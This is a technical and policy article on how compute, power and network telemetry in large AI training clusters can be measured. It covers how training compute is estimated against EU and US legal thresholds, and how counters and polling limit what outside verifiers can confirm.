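# Telemetry and monitoring of compute and network traffic in frontier AI training clusters

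## Training clusters, their networks and what is measured in them

Telemetry means measurements that equipment takes automatically and sends elsewhere for storage or analysis. In an AI data centre, the equipment includes processors, network switches, power supplies and cooling plant, and engineers collect the readings mainly to keep it all running. Outsiders have begun to want the readings too, because some laws apply only above a certain amount of training computation, and proposals for international agreements on AI assume that one state could check what another state's data centres are doing. Whether the readings can serve these purposes depends a good deal on how a training cluster is laid out and how its activity varies over time.

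### From chip to building

A training cluster is a group of computers that work on a single model at the same time. The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips that specialise in multiplying large matrices. In most published accounts these are NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a guide for cloud providers, starts with a compute tray, a flat server with four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs). Eighteen compute trays and nine trays of switches fill a rack of 72 GPUs. Up to sixteen racks (1,152 GPUs) form a pod, and a site can hold up to 64 pods. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 racks, more than this design allows, so companies that build at that scale have their own layouts.

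*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a Meta cluster of 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs at a 150-megawatt (MW) site. The site has five buildings of about 30 MW, each with four data halls. Meta puts 36 GPUs in a rack and calls a joined pair of racks a pod, though the meaning of "pod" varies between companies. Racks of storage, CPU servers, switches and cooling gear stand among the GPU racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site near Atlanta with 72 GPUs per rack, at about 140 kilowatts per rack. The building has two storeys because stacking the racks shortens the cables.

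Clusters of this size are no longer the largest. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites, added about 100,000 NVIDIA B300 chips and 197 MW to its estimate for OpenAI's Abilene site (*AI data centers updates*, 2026), which suggests about 200 MW for every 100,000 recent GPUs. The largest site in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 MW in November.

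### The networks

The GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary network of short copper links. Copper is cheap for links of up to three to five metres, and longer links use optical fibre, according to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026). In NVIDIA's reference design for the DGX SuperPOD, a ready-made cluster, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip in the rack (NVIDIA, 2025). Each GPU's connections together carry 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is fast enough for software to treat the rack's 72 GPUs almost as a single processor.

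The compute network, also called the back-end, scale-out or east-west network, connects the racks, mostly over fibre. It relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data from one machine's memory to another's without tying up the CPUs. NVIDIA's SuperPOD provides 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for each GPU, while Meta rearranged its servers to provide 800. Even 800 Gb/s is only about a ninth of what NVLink offers in each direction. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network in which delay grows with distance. Compared with the delay within a rack, the delay is 7 times as long between racks in the same zone (a section of a building), 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. The links that leave a zone can also carry only about a third as much data as the links inside it.

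A storage network connects the servers to the file systems that hold training data and saved copies of the model. In the SuperPOD, each four-GPU tray has two 200 Gb/s connections to this network. Storage traffic there shares Ethernet switches with the in-band management network, and software separates the two. Other sites use separate cables. This difference matters to an outside inspector because, as nacicankaya points out, a wire's location is stronger evidence of what it carries than the labels on the data.

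Management traffic runs over two networks. The in-band network carries user logins, job scheduling and connections to outside services such as code repositories. The out-of-band network is slow, about 1 Gb/s per port, and connects to the management port of nearly every device, including the switches and the power distribution units in the racks. Administrators use it to control the hardware and collect much of its telemetry, and ordinary users have no reason to access it.

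Finally, edge links run through routers and firewalls to the outside world. They carry edge traffic, which network engineers call north-south traffic, and the outbound part is egress. Traffic between chips or storage inside the data centre is internal traffic. NVIDIA recommends at least two 100 Gb/s links between a SuperPOD and its owner's wider network. The basic SuperPOD unit has 576 GPUs with 400 Gb/s each on the compute network, so the recommended minimum capacity of the outside links is about a thousandth of the compute network's.

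### One training step

Training repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran training on about 98,000 GPUs. The cluster holds 10 to 20 complete copies of the model, called replicas, each spread over several thousand GPUs in one zone or building. Engineers divide the work to suit the network links. GPUs that share a single matrix multiplication must exchange results constantly, so they sit close together on the fastest connections. GPUs that hold different layers of the model can be further apart. Replicas need to exchange results only once per step, and can do so between buildings.

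| Phase | What happens | Accelerators | Busiest links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Each replica runs a batch of training data through the model and computes the error of its predictions | Near full load | NVLink, and the compute network within a building |
| Backward pass | Each replica works back through the layers to find the gradients, which give the change in each parameter that would reduce the error | Near full load | The same links, plus the gradient exchange once it starts |
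| Gradient exchange | GPUs with the same part of the model in different replicas add up their gradients | Lightly loaded if the backward pass has already ended | Compute network between zones and buildings |
| Optimiser update | Each GPU adjusts its parameters using the summed gradients | Briefly busy, largely with memory | Little traffic |
| Checkpoint (occasional) | GPUs write the state of the model to storage | Mostly idle until the write ends | Storage network |

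A step took about 20 seconds on average in Meta's run, and the GPUs saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. Checkpoint files can run to terabytes. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes, more often than the checkpoints. When a single fault stopped the whole cluster for ten minutes, only 44% of the time went into useful training. Letting the healthy replicas continue training raised that share to 80%.

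The cycle shows up in the electricity supply. Engineers usually model each step as a high-power computation phase and a low-power communication phase, as in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In the worked example of *EasyRider* (2026), a job on 50,000 GPUs draws 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a 66.7 MW swing for 100,000 GPUs of the older H100 type, with steps of one to ten seconds. The high-power phase typically takes up 55 to 80% of the cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

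These are simplified pictures. Meta starts exchanging gradients while the backward pass is still running, so the chips wait at low power only for communication that continues after the computation ends. Operators also have reason to smooth their power draw, since swings of this size can endanger the grid. Ardestani and colleagues filled the gaps by running dummy calculations on the GPUs, which completely removed the training pulses at the scale of a whole site and slowed training by less than 3%. A steady power reading is therefore weak evidence that no training is taking place.

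### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor may have to establish how much compute the cluster used. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind neural networks use, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a modern rack at about half an exaFLOP/s (5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s), so 1,400 racks would peak at about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real training achieves only part of the peak, called utilisation. Counting chips and days is a poor substitute for measurement because, as Meta's lost hours show, the same cluster could do nearly twice as much training in the same month under one recovery scheme as under another.

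Rules on AI often distinguish training a model from inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers, but the two have become harder to tell apart from the hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that first trained for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, then went through about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. For every GPU that updated the model during this phase, between 3.9 and 5.4 ran inference, so about four-fifths of the chips used in this part of training would individually have looked like they were serving customers.

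The remaining question is what data left the site, and the obvious worry is theft of a model's parameters. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model of two trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these would take up 4 terabytes, which the two edge links that NVIDIA recommends as a minimum could carry out in under three minutes at full speed. The boundary to monitor is hard to place, though, because the compute network of a large cluster runs between buildings, and Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to another in Wisconsin over a dedicated fibre network so that work can spread across both. The Beam model practised in sandboxes (isolated computers where it could act safely) on more than 20 clusters in four regions, so at least some of its reinforcement learning traffic must have crossed a site boundary. Anyone who monitors outbound traffic first has to decide where the boundary is and which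 crossings are routine.

### Who asks, and with how much help

The operator runs the cluster, and its engineers can monitor it most easily because they can change the software to report whatever they need. Meta's fault-finding tool gathers traces from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers injected. Those tests covered accidental faults in jobs of a few hundred GPUs, and no one was trying to mislead the tool. The operator's security staff have the same access but less reason to trust the data, because an intruder or a disloyal employee may be able to alter it.

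A cloud provider owns the machines, and its customer decides what runs on them. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* recommends tagging each reading with a time and a resource identifier so that the provider can attribute it to the right customer. The provider can collect readings from switches and power meters without the customer's help, but may need that help to collect readings from software on a rented server if the customer controls the server.

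A regulator usually starts with the operator's declaration of what work the chips performed. It can demand the supporting records and punish a false declaration, but unless it has its own instruments, those records come from the operator it is checking.

The hardest case is the treaty verifier, an outside party that checks a declaration on behalf of other states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard that verification must work even against a state determined to hide a violation. A state might well be tempted to cheat, since it could fall behind rivals that do not show the same restraint. The paper divides verification into confirming that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Instruments inside a cluster can help with all of this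 except finding hidden data centres, which falls to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The verifier can count on some cooperation, because the operator has to let the instruments in. But the operator also has model parameters and customer data to protect, and nacicankaya assumes that an operator who takes part in the procedure may still be cheating.

### The vocabulary of readings

All these parties work with a few basic kinds of reading. A counter is a running total that only rises. For example, a switch port counts the bytes it has sent, and subtracting an earlier reading from a later one gives the traffic in between. A gauge measures a current state, such as a rack's power draw, which can rise or fall. An event is a record of a single occurrence, such as the log entry a server writes when a GPU's memory fails. Such memory faults caused more than a fifth of the unexpected interruptions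 in a Meta training job on 32,000 GPUs.

Monitoring systems collect readings by polling or by streaming telemetry. In polling, a central system requests readings from each device at fixed intervals. Meta's collector, for example, polls critical power equipment as often as every three seconds. In streaming telemetry, the device sends readings without a request, either on a schedule or when something changes. NVIDIA's monitoring design collects network health data this way through gNMI, a protocol that lets a switch push updates to a subscriber.

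Sampling means measuring only some moments or items and using them to represent the rest. Meta's rack power readings are sampled twice. A chip in the power supply samples voltage and current and sends a figure every tenth of a second to another processor, which averages the figures over one second. The log then keeps one of these averages every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues compared the results with measurements from an oscilloscope and from sensors further up the supply, and found that the power supplies' readings were consistently too high. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings came closest to the true figure. Overstated readings are harmless for an engineer who wants to avoid tripping a circuit breaker, but a verifier who used them uncorrected to estimate compute would overestimate it.

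## Counting the compute used in a training run

A developer or regulator can calculate the compute used in a training run from the model's design, as the number of operations its training required, or from the hardware, as the number of operations the chips performed. The two methods use different records, so each can be used to check the other. If the results differ, there may be an error or a false declaration, or the two sides may disagree about what to include in the total, which the laws that rely on these totals only partly specify.

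### Counting from the model

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in tokens (words or parts of words). In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token. During the forward pass, each parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips have to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its parameters. Together that makes about six operations per parameter per token:

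training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 2×10¹¹ parameters (200 billion) and 2×10¹³ training tokens (20 trillion) therefore needs about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP.

Some large models use a sparse design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, the formula needs the number of active parameters, which are the ones a single token uses. Suppose the model above has two trillion parameters but uses only 200 billion of them for each token. Its compute is still 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, but using the full parameter count would give 2.4×10²⁶, which is above California's legal threshold.

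The formula also leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. This part grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used texts of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10²⁵ from the detailed calculation. The study recommends a more detailed formula if training moves mainly to texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

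A developer can apply this method before training starts, and the result will hold if the run goes to plan. To check the result, an outsider needs to know the model's architecture and the size of its dataset, which many developers treat as trade secrets.

### Counting from the hardware

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

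NVIDIA's H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 of these chips together perform about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that rate, the run of 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days.

Erben and colleagues recommend this method for regulation. It works for any training technique, a compute provider can help confirm the number of chips, and the developer can keep the architecture secret. However, it cannot distinguish between two kinds of work on the same chip, and it misses work on hardware that the developer does not control, such as when another company's model generates some of the training data.

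The two methods gave similar results for models whose developers had disclosed enough information to apply both. In an earlier comparison that Erben and colleagues cite, the results agreed within a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some figures. That is accurate enough to rank models by size, but not always to determine whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because one method could give 7×10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.4×10²⁵.

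Utilisation is probably the main source of error. The number of chips, their peak speed and the dates of the run are all fairly easy to establish, but utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, give the example of an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of about 3×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08×10²³ FLOP, just above another of the EU's thresholds, at 10²³. At 40%, the result would be 8.6×10²², just below the threshold.

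### Operations that the chips repeat

Model FLOP are the operations the training calculation requires, while hardware FLOP are all the operations the chips executed, including any repeated operations. The formula with the factor of six gives model FLOP, and a measurement on the chips gives hardware FLOP.

The most important repeated work is recomputing activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them later. If they discard all of them, the chips perform an extra forward pass, which raises the compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A run that the developer correctly declares as 10²⁵ model FLOP is then about 1.33×10²⁵ hardware FLOP. If the cluster also has to repeat an eighth of its work after failures, the total reaches 1.5×10²⁵.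 Recomputing only some of the activations reduces the gap between model FLOP and hardware FLOP.

An honest developer and a careful inspector could therefore reach counts that differ by half, and both be right. The inspector could not resolve the difference by examining the finished model, because recomputation does not change the result of training. The inspector would need the training code or the logs, or would have to rerun part of the job and count the operations.

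### What "utilisation" measures

Researchers usually use "utilisation" to mean model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the ratio of the tokens a cluster processes per second to the number it could process at peak speed. Hardware FLOP utilisation also includes the recomputation of activations, which MFU leaves out, so a run with an MFU of 40% and full recomputation has a hardware utilisation of about 53%.

MFU cannot be used to check one formula against the other, because it is itself calculated from the parameter and token counts. A developer multiplies tokens per second by the operations each token requires, usually six per parameter, and divides by the peak speed of the chips. When that figure is put into the hardware formula, the peak speed and the number of chips cancel, leaving six times parameters times tokens. The two methods therefore agree even if the developer has misstated the size of the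 model. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from the chips themselves.

The most familiar chip reading, the GPU utilisation percentage shown by NVIDIA's standard command-line tool, nvidia-smi, is unsuitable for counting compute. It measures the share of a short sampling period, a second or less, during which at least one program was running on the GPU. A program that uses a small corner of the chip counts as much as a matrix multiplication at full speed, and so does a communication program that is waiting for data from other GPUs. The reading can therefore stay near 100% throughout a training run whose true utilisation is 40%. Using it in the example above would give 6×10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.4×10²⁵. The European Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" in its hardware formula without defining the term further. Its examples use 50%, so it presumably means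 a share of peak speed, but a provider could enter the nvidia-smi figure in good faith.

NVIDIA's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager, offers finer counters. Some measure the share of clock cycles in which the GPU's processing units had work assigned, and others measure the share in which a particular type of circuit was active. The most useful counter here covers the tensor cores, which perform the matrix multiplications. Multiplying tensor core activity by the clock speed and the operations per cycle gives a reasonable estimate of hardware FLOP. The clock speed matters because chips slow down when they get hot or reach a power limit, and the operations per cycle depend on the number format. A running total of operations would be simpler, but even a 64-bit counter would overflow after about five hours at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

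Utilisation also has to be measured over the same hours as the duration. At the scale of Meta's largest runs, a cluster can lose more than half of its training time to faults. Multiplying the utilisation measured during productive hours by the full length of such a run would give more than twice the true compute.

### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it, which may be before training starts. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video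 from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines give both formulas and let the provider choose between them. The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and report the result to two significant figures, which is much more precise than the permitted error. Within that margin, a provider that reports 7.7×10²⁴ FLOP could have used slightly more than 10²⁵, and one that reports 1.4×10²⁵ could have used slightly less. An acceptable estimate between these figures therefore does not establish which side of the threshold a model is on. The Commission asks providers whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor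 their compute closely, but only an estimate that meets the threshold triggers a notification.

Even a 30% error margin is too strict for a provider that guesses its utilisation. If it assumes 40% and the real figure is 20% or 60%, the estimate is wrong by half the reported value. The formula based on the model has a smaller problem. The Commission limits it to transformers with far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, so that the extra compute for attention is negligible. But any modern language model meets that condition, including those trained on texts long enough that the formula noticeably underestimates the compute used.

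American state laws set a higher threshold than the EU and go into less detail. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Most duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The example of 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of California's.

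The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and counting rule. An earlier version applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained to imitate its outputs), according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the present version in March 2026, and enforcement starts on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The order required companies to report training runs above that size to the federal government.

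Neither state's definition includes a formula or a permitted error. A training run that takes 9×10²⁵ model FLOP executes 1.2×10²⁶ with full recomputation, and the phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" could refer to either number. California may resolve this ambiguity, since its Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. One of the criteria is whether outsiders can verify that a model meets the definition.

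### What belongs in the total

| Type of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed activations | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Operations in low-precision formats | Each counts as one operation | Integer and floating-point operations both count, with no weighting |
| Failed experiments | Excluded if they contributed only lessons for staff | Not addressed |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
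| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Included, with any discarded samples | Not addressed |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Training a separate reward model | Excluded | Not addressed |

Number formats matter mainly for the hardware method and do not affect the count from the model. Chips can represent a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak speed. An inspector who multiplied the measured utilisation by the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run would therefore count only half of the compute. Runs often mix formats, and if training in one format shares a GPU with inference in another, the utilisation reading does not separate them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format in such cases, which would overestimate the compute.

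They also argue for counting all formats equally because, for the same number of operations, a 32-bit model performs only slightly better than a 16-bit one. The argument is weaker for extreme formats. The experimental BitNet design replaces most multiplications with additions, and Erben and colleagues calculate that its factor could fall from 6 to as little as 0.16. But they derived that number from energy savings. Additions are operations too, so the count would fall by much less under the EU's rule.

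A failed run can reasonably be left out of the count if it contributed to later models only through what the engineers learned. To leave it out, a verifier needs to know what happened to its parameters, because the European Commission counts the compute that went into them if the developer used them as the starting point for another model. The Commission applies the same rule to merged models, which goes further than its advisers did. Erben and colleagues considered ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, combined into a single mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest, 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶. They concede that developers could exploit their approach to hide compute.

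Fine-tuning by the original developer always counts. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider with its own duties once the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, that is 8×10²⁴ FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

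Compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data is harder to count, because much of the work is generating text rather than training on it. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and it counts the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which is about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the chosen ten takes 60. A developer that counted only the training tokens would report less than a quarter of the total.

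Erben and colleagues would have left out the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that such data resembles text by human authors, that one dataset can serve many models, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission's compromise oddly lets a developer lower its official total by publishing the data.

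### Compute accounting

All these rules concern runs that the developer declares. To find out whether it left one out, a verifier can treat the capacity of the cluster as a budget. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks that the entries are true, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run:

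unexplained compute = capacity − verified declared work

One way to check an entry is to rerun part of the declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the total compute from physical sensors such as power meters, whose reliability is a separate problem.

The error this method can tolerate depends on the size of the cluster and the length of the period. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 50,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier can leave about 6% of that unexplained and still rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 60% if it only needs to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 chips over a full year, these limits fall to 0.8% and 8%. Checking every month instead of every year does not help by itself, because a hidden run can continue from one month to the next and the unexplained amounts add up. The EU's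 30% margin is tolerable for a single declaration, but in the 90-day example it could hide nearly five runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's threshold is in model FLOP, but a compute budget has to be in hardware FLOP, since repeated operations also use chip time. If the cluster spent the 90 days on correctly declared work with full recomputation, and the verifier subtracted the declared model FLOP from the hardware total, about 3.9×10²⁵ FLOP would appear to be missing. The verifier therefore needs each job's model FLOP to compare with the threshold and its hardware FLOP to account for the cluster's compute.

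Capacity is also hard to define. If the verifier uses the theoretical peak, more than half of the compute budget will be unaccounted for even at an honest site. If it uses the utilisation that the operator reports, the operator could claim that a job ran slowly and use the spare compute for something else. The verifier needs to know how fast a given job should run on a given cluster, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

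Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult overall. They add that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres and add up the unexplained compute across all of them.

### Audits of cloud customers

Cloud providers already keep similar records because they charge customers for chip time. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026), Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor review a provider's allocation logs, billing records and usage data to establish how much compute, in FLOP, each customer received. The audits would be used to enforce limits that the United States might place on foreign cloud companies as a condition of buying American chips. No such limits existed in July 2026, and US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips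 through the cloud. Because the audits are fairly intrusive, they would cover only customers in high-risk countries who exceed some number of GPU-hours per quarter. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and estimate that such mechanisms could be in place within about a year.

These audits give an upper limit on compute, because they measure what the customer could have used. Billing records should be accurate to within a few per cent, since the customer has a reason to dispute overcharging, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from converting hours into FLOP. The example run takes about 16.7 million GPU-hours. At peak speed that is 6×10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, so an auditor with no information about utilisation can conclude that the customer stayed below 10²⁶. With 8-bit numbers the peak doubles to 1.2×10²⁶, and the conclusion holds only if utilisation was below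 83%, which is a safe assumption given the usual range of 20% to 60%. At 16 bits, the usual utilisation range gives between 1.2×10²⁵ and 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP, all above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but billing records do not show whether the customer trained one model, trained twenty or served chatbot users.

A customer can also split a training run between cloud providers so that no single bill looks large. An auditor could then have an accurate figure for every account and still miss the run. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information about customers, much as banks do to detect fraud.

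## Polled counters: intervals, overflow and resets

To measure how much data a link carried or how many operations a chip performed, a monitor usually reads a counter. Counters suit polling because each reading includes all activity since the previous one. This works only if the counter doesn't overflow or get reset between polls. The 32-bit byte counters that switches still offer overflow in less than a tenth of a second on a fully loaded 400 Gb/s link.

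### From two readings to a rate

If a collector reads a port's byte counter as C₁ at time t₁ and as C₂ at time t₂, then:

average rate = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The arithmetic is the same whether the collector polls the switch or the switch streams its totals. *Structure of Management Information Version 2 (SMIv2)* (McCloghrie, 1999), the internet standard RFC 2578, defines the counters that collectors read through SNMP, the long-established protocol for polling network equipment. A single reading means very little because these counters have no defined starting value. A port that shows 9×10¹⁴ bytes may have sent them this month or over several years.

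Polls every few seconds or minutes are typical, according to NVIDIA. If a port is idle except for one second at 400 Gb/s, it sends 50 GB in that second. A collector that reads the port's 64-bit byte counter every 60 seconds will record all 50 GB but report an average of 6.7 Gb/s over the minute, which hides the burst. If the collector misses a poll, the next difference covers two minutes and still includes the 50 GB, but it doesn't show in which minute the port sent the data. A missed reading of a gauge, such as power draw, can't be recovered from later readings.

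A verifier often needs only totals. For example, two good readings of each edge port's outbound counter may be enough to check whether a 4 TB copy of a model has left the building since yesterday. If the counters rose by 1 TB in total, the copy did not leave through those ports.

Rates are more prone to error because they also depend on the time between readings. If a reading comes three seconds late and the software still divides by 60 seconds, the rate for that interval is 5% too high. GÉANT, which runs the network between Europe's research institutions, also warns that delays in updating a device's published counters can cause errors.

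Monitoring software may also report something other than the plain difference between readings. *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?* (Volz, 2021) describes the calculation in Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system. The first and last readings in a time window rarely fall on its edges, so Prometheus extends the slope between them to cover the whole window. With readings 15 seconds apart and a one-minute window, four readings span 45 seconds, so Prometheus multiplies the increase by 60/45 and the 50 GB burst appears as 67 GB. If the burst falls between the last reading of one window and the first reading of the next, it appears in neither. The errors cancel out over many bursts, as the designers intended, but a verifier interested in one transfer should subtract the raw readings.

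### Overflow

A counter with N bits can show 2ᴺ different values. After the largest, 2ᴺ − 1, it starts again from zero. If a 32-bit byte counter shows 4,000,000,000 at one poll and 500,000,000 at the next, plain subtraction gives a negative number. The collector corrects this by adding 2³², or 4,294,967,296, and gets an increase of 794,967,296 bytes. In general:

increase = (C₂ − C₁) modulo 2ᴺ

The result is correct only if the true increase was less than 2ᴺ. If the counter rises by exactly 2ᴺ, it returns to its previous value, and the collector cannot distinguish this from no traffic. The interval between readings must therefore be shorter than 2ᴺ divided by the fastest rate at which the counter can rise. The table gives this limit for links at full load.

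| Link speed | 32-bit counter of bytes | 32-bit counter of four-byte units | 64-bit counter of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 34 s | 137 s | 4,700 years |
| 10 Gb/s | 3.4 s | 14 s | 470 years |
| 100 Gb/s | 0.34 s | 1.4 s | 47 years |
| 400 Gb/s | 0.086 s | 0.34 s | 11.7 years |
| 800 Gb/s | 0.043 s | 0.17 s | 5.8 years |

Suppose a collector reads a 32-bit byte counter every five minutes on a 10 Gb/s link at full load. The port sends 375 GB between readings, which takes the counter through its full range 87 times with 1.34 GB left over. The collector calculates the rate from the 1.34 GB alone and reports 36 Mb/s, less than 0.5% of the true rate. No later calculation can recover the true total from the two readings, because 88 possible totals from 1.34 GB to 375 GB, spaced 4.29 GB apart, fit them equally well.

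Faster polling helps only up to a point. GÉANT calculates that even polling a 32-bit counter once per second, which it considers excessive for most purposes, fails above 34 Gb/s. A missed poll is also more likely to lose data when the counter is narrow. On a 1 Gb/s link, a 30-second interval is just short enough for a 32-bit counter, but one missed reading stretches the interval to 60 seconds, and the total for that period can't be recovered.

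McCloghrie and Kastenholz (2000) solved the problem in *The Interfaces Group MIB* (RFC 2863), the standard for port counters, by requiring 64-bit byte counters on all ports faster than 20 Mb/s. They calculate that such a counter takes just under five years to overflow at 1 terabit per second. Overflowing it in half an hour would require a link of about 82,000 terabits per second (the standard gives 81,000,000, apparently because of a unit error).

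They also kept the old counters so that existing software would continue to work. On a fast port, the 32-bit counter now shows the lowest 32 bits of the 64-bit total. A switch that follows the standard therefore has two byte counts for the same traffic, and the 32-bit count is useless on a fast link. A user of pfSense, an open-source firewall, complained that the counters on links of a gigabit or more overflowed every few seconds. The developers closed the complaint as "Not a Bug" and pointed to the 64-bit versions. An inspector who receives a log of port traffic needs to know whether it came from the 32-bit or the 64-bit counter.

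### How wide a FLOP counter has to be

A 64-bit counter is large enough for counting bytes but too small for counting FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would overflow the counter, which has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8×10¹⁹) values, in 5.1 hours. In a rack of 72 GPUs with a combined peak of half an exaFLOP/s, each GPU running at that peak would overflow its own counter in about 44 minutes.

A reading every minute is well within these limits, so the risk is reading too rarely. Suppose a verifier reads 64-bit FLOP counters on 50,000 chips only at the start and end of a training run. The difference between a chip's two readings is less than about 1.8×10¹⁹, however many operations the chip has performed, so the total cannot exceed 9.2×10²³ FLOP. A run of any size would appear to be below a tenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

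The number of bits needed to store a total is its base-2 logarithm, rounded up, so 10²⁵ FLOP needs 84 bits and 10²⁶ FLOP needs 87. Keeping a separate total for each chip saves some bits, but not enough. If 10²⁶ FLOP is split equally among 50,000 chips, each chip's total is 2×10²¹ FLOP, which still needs 71 bits.

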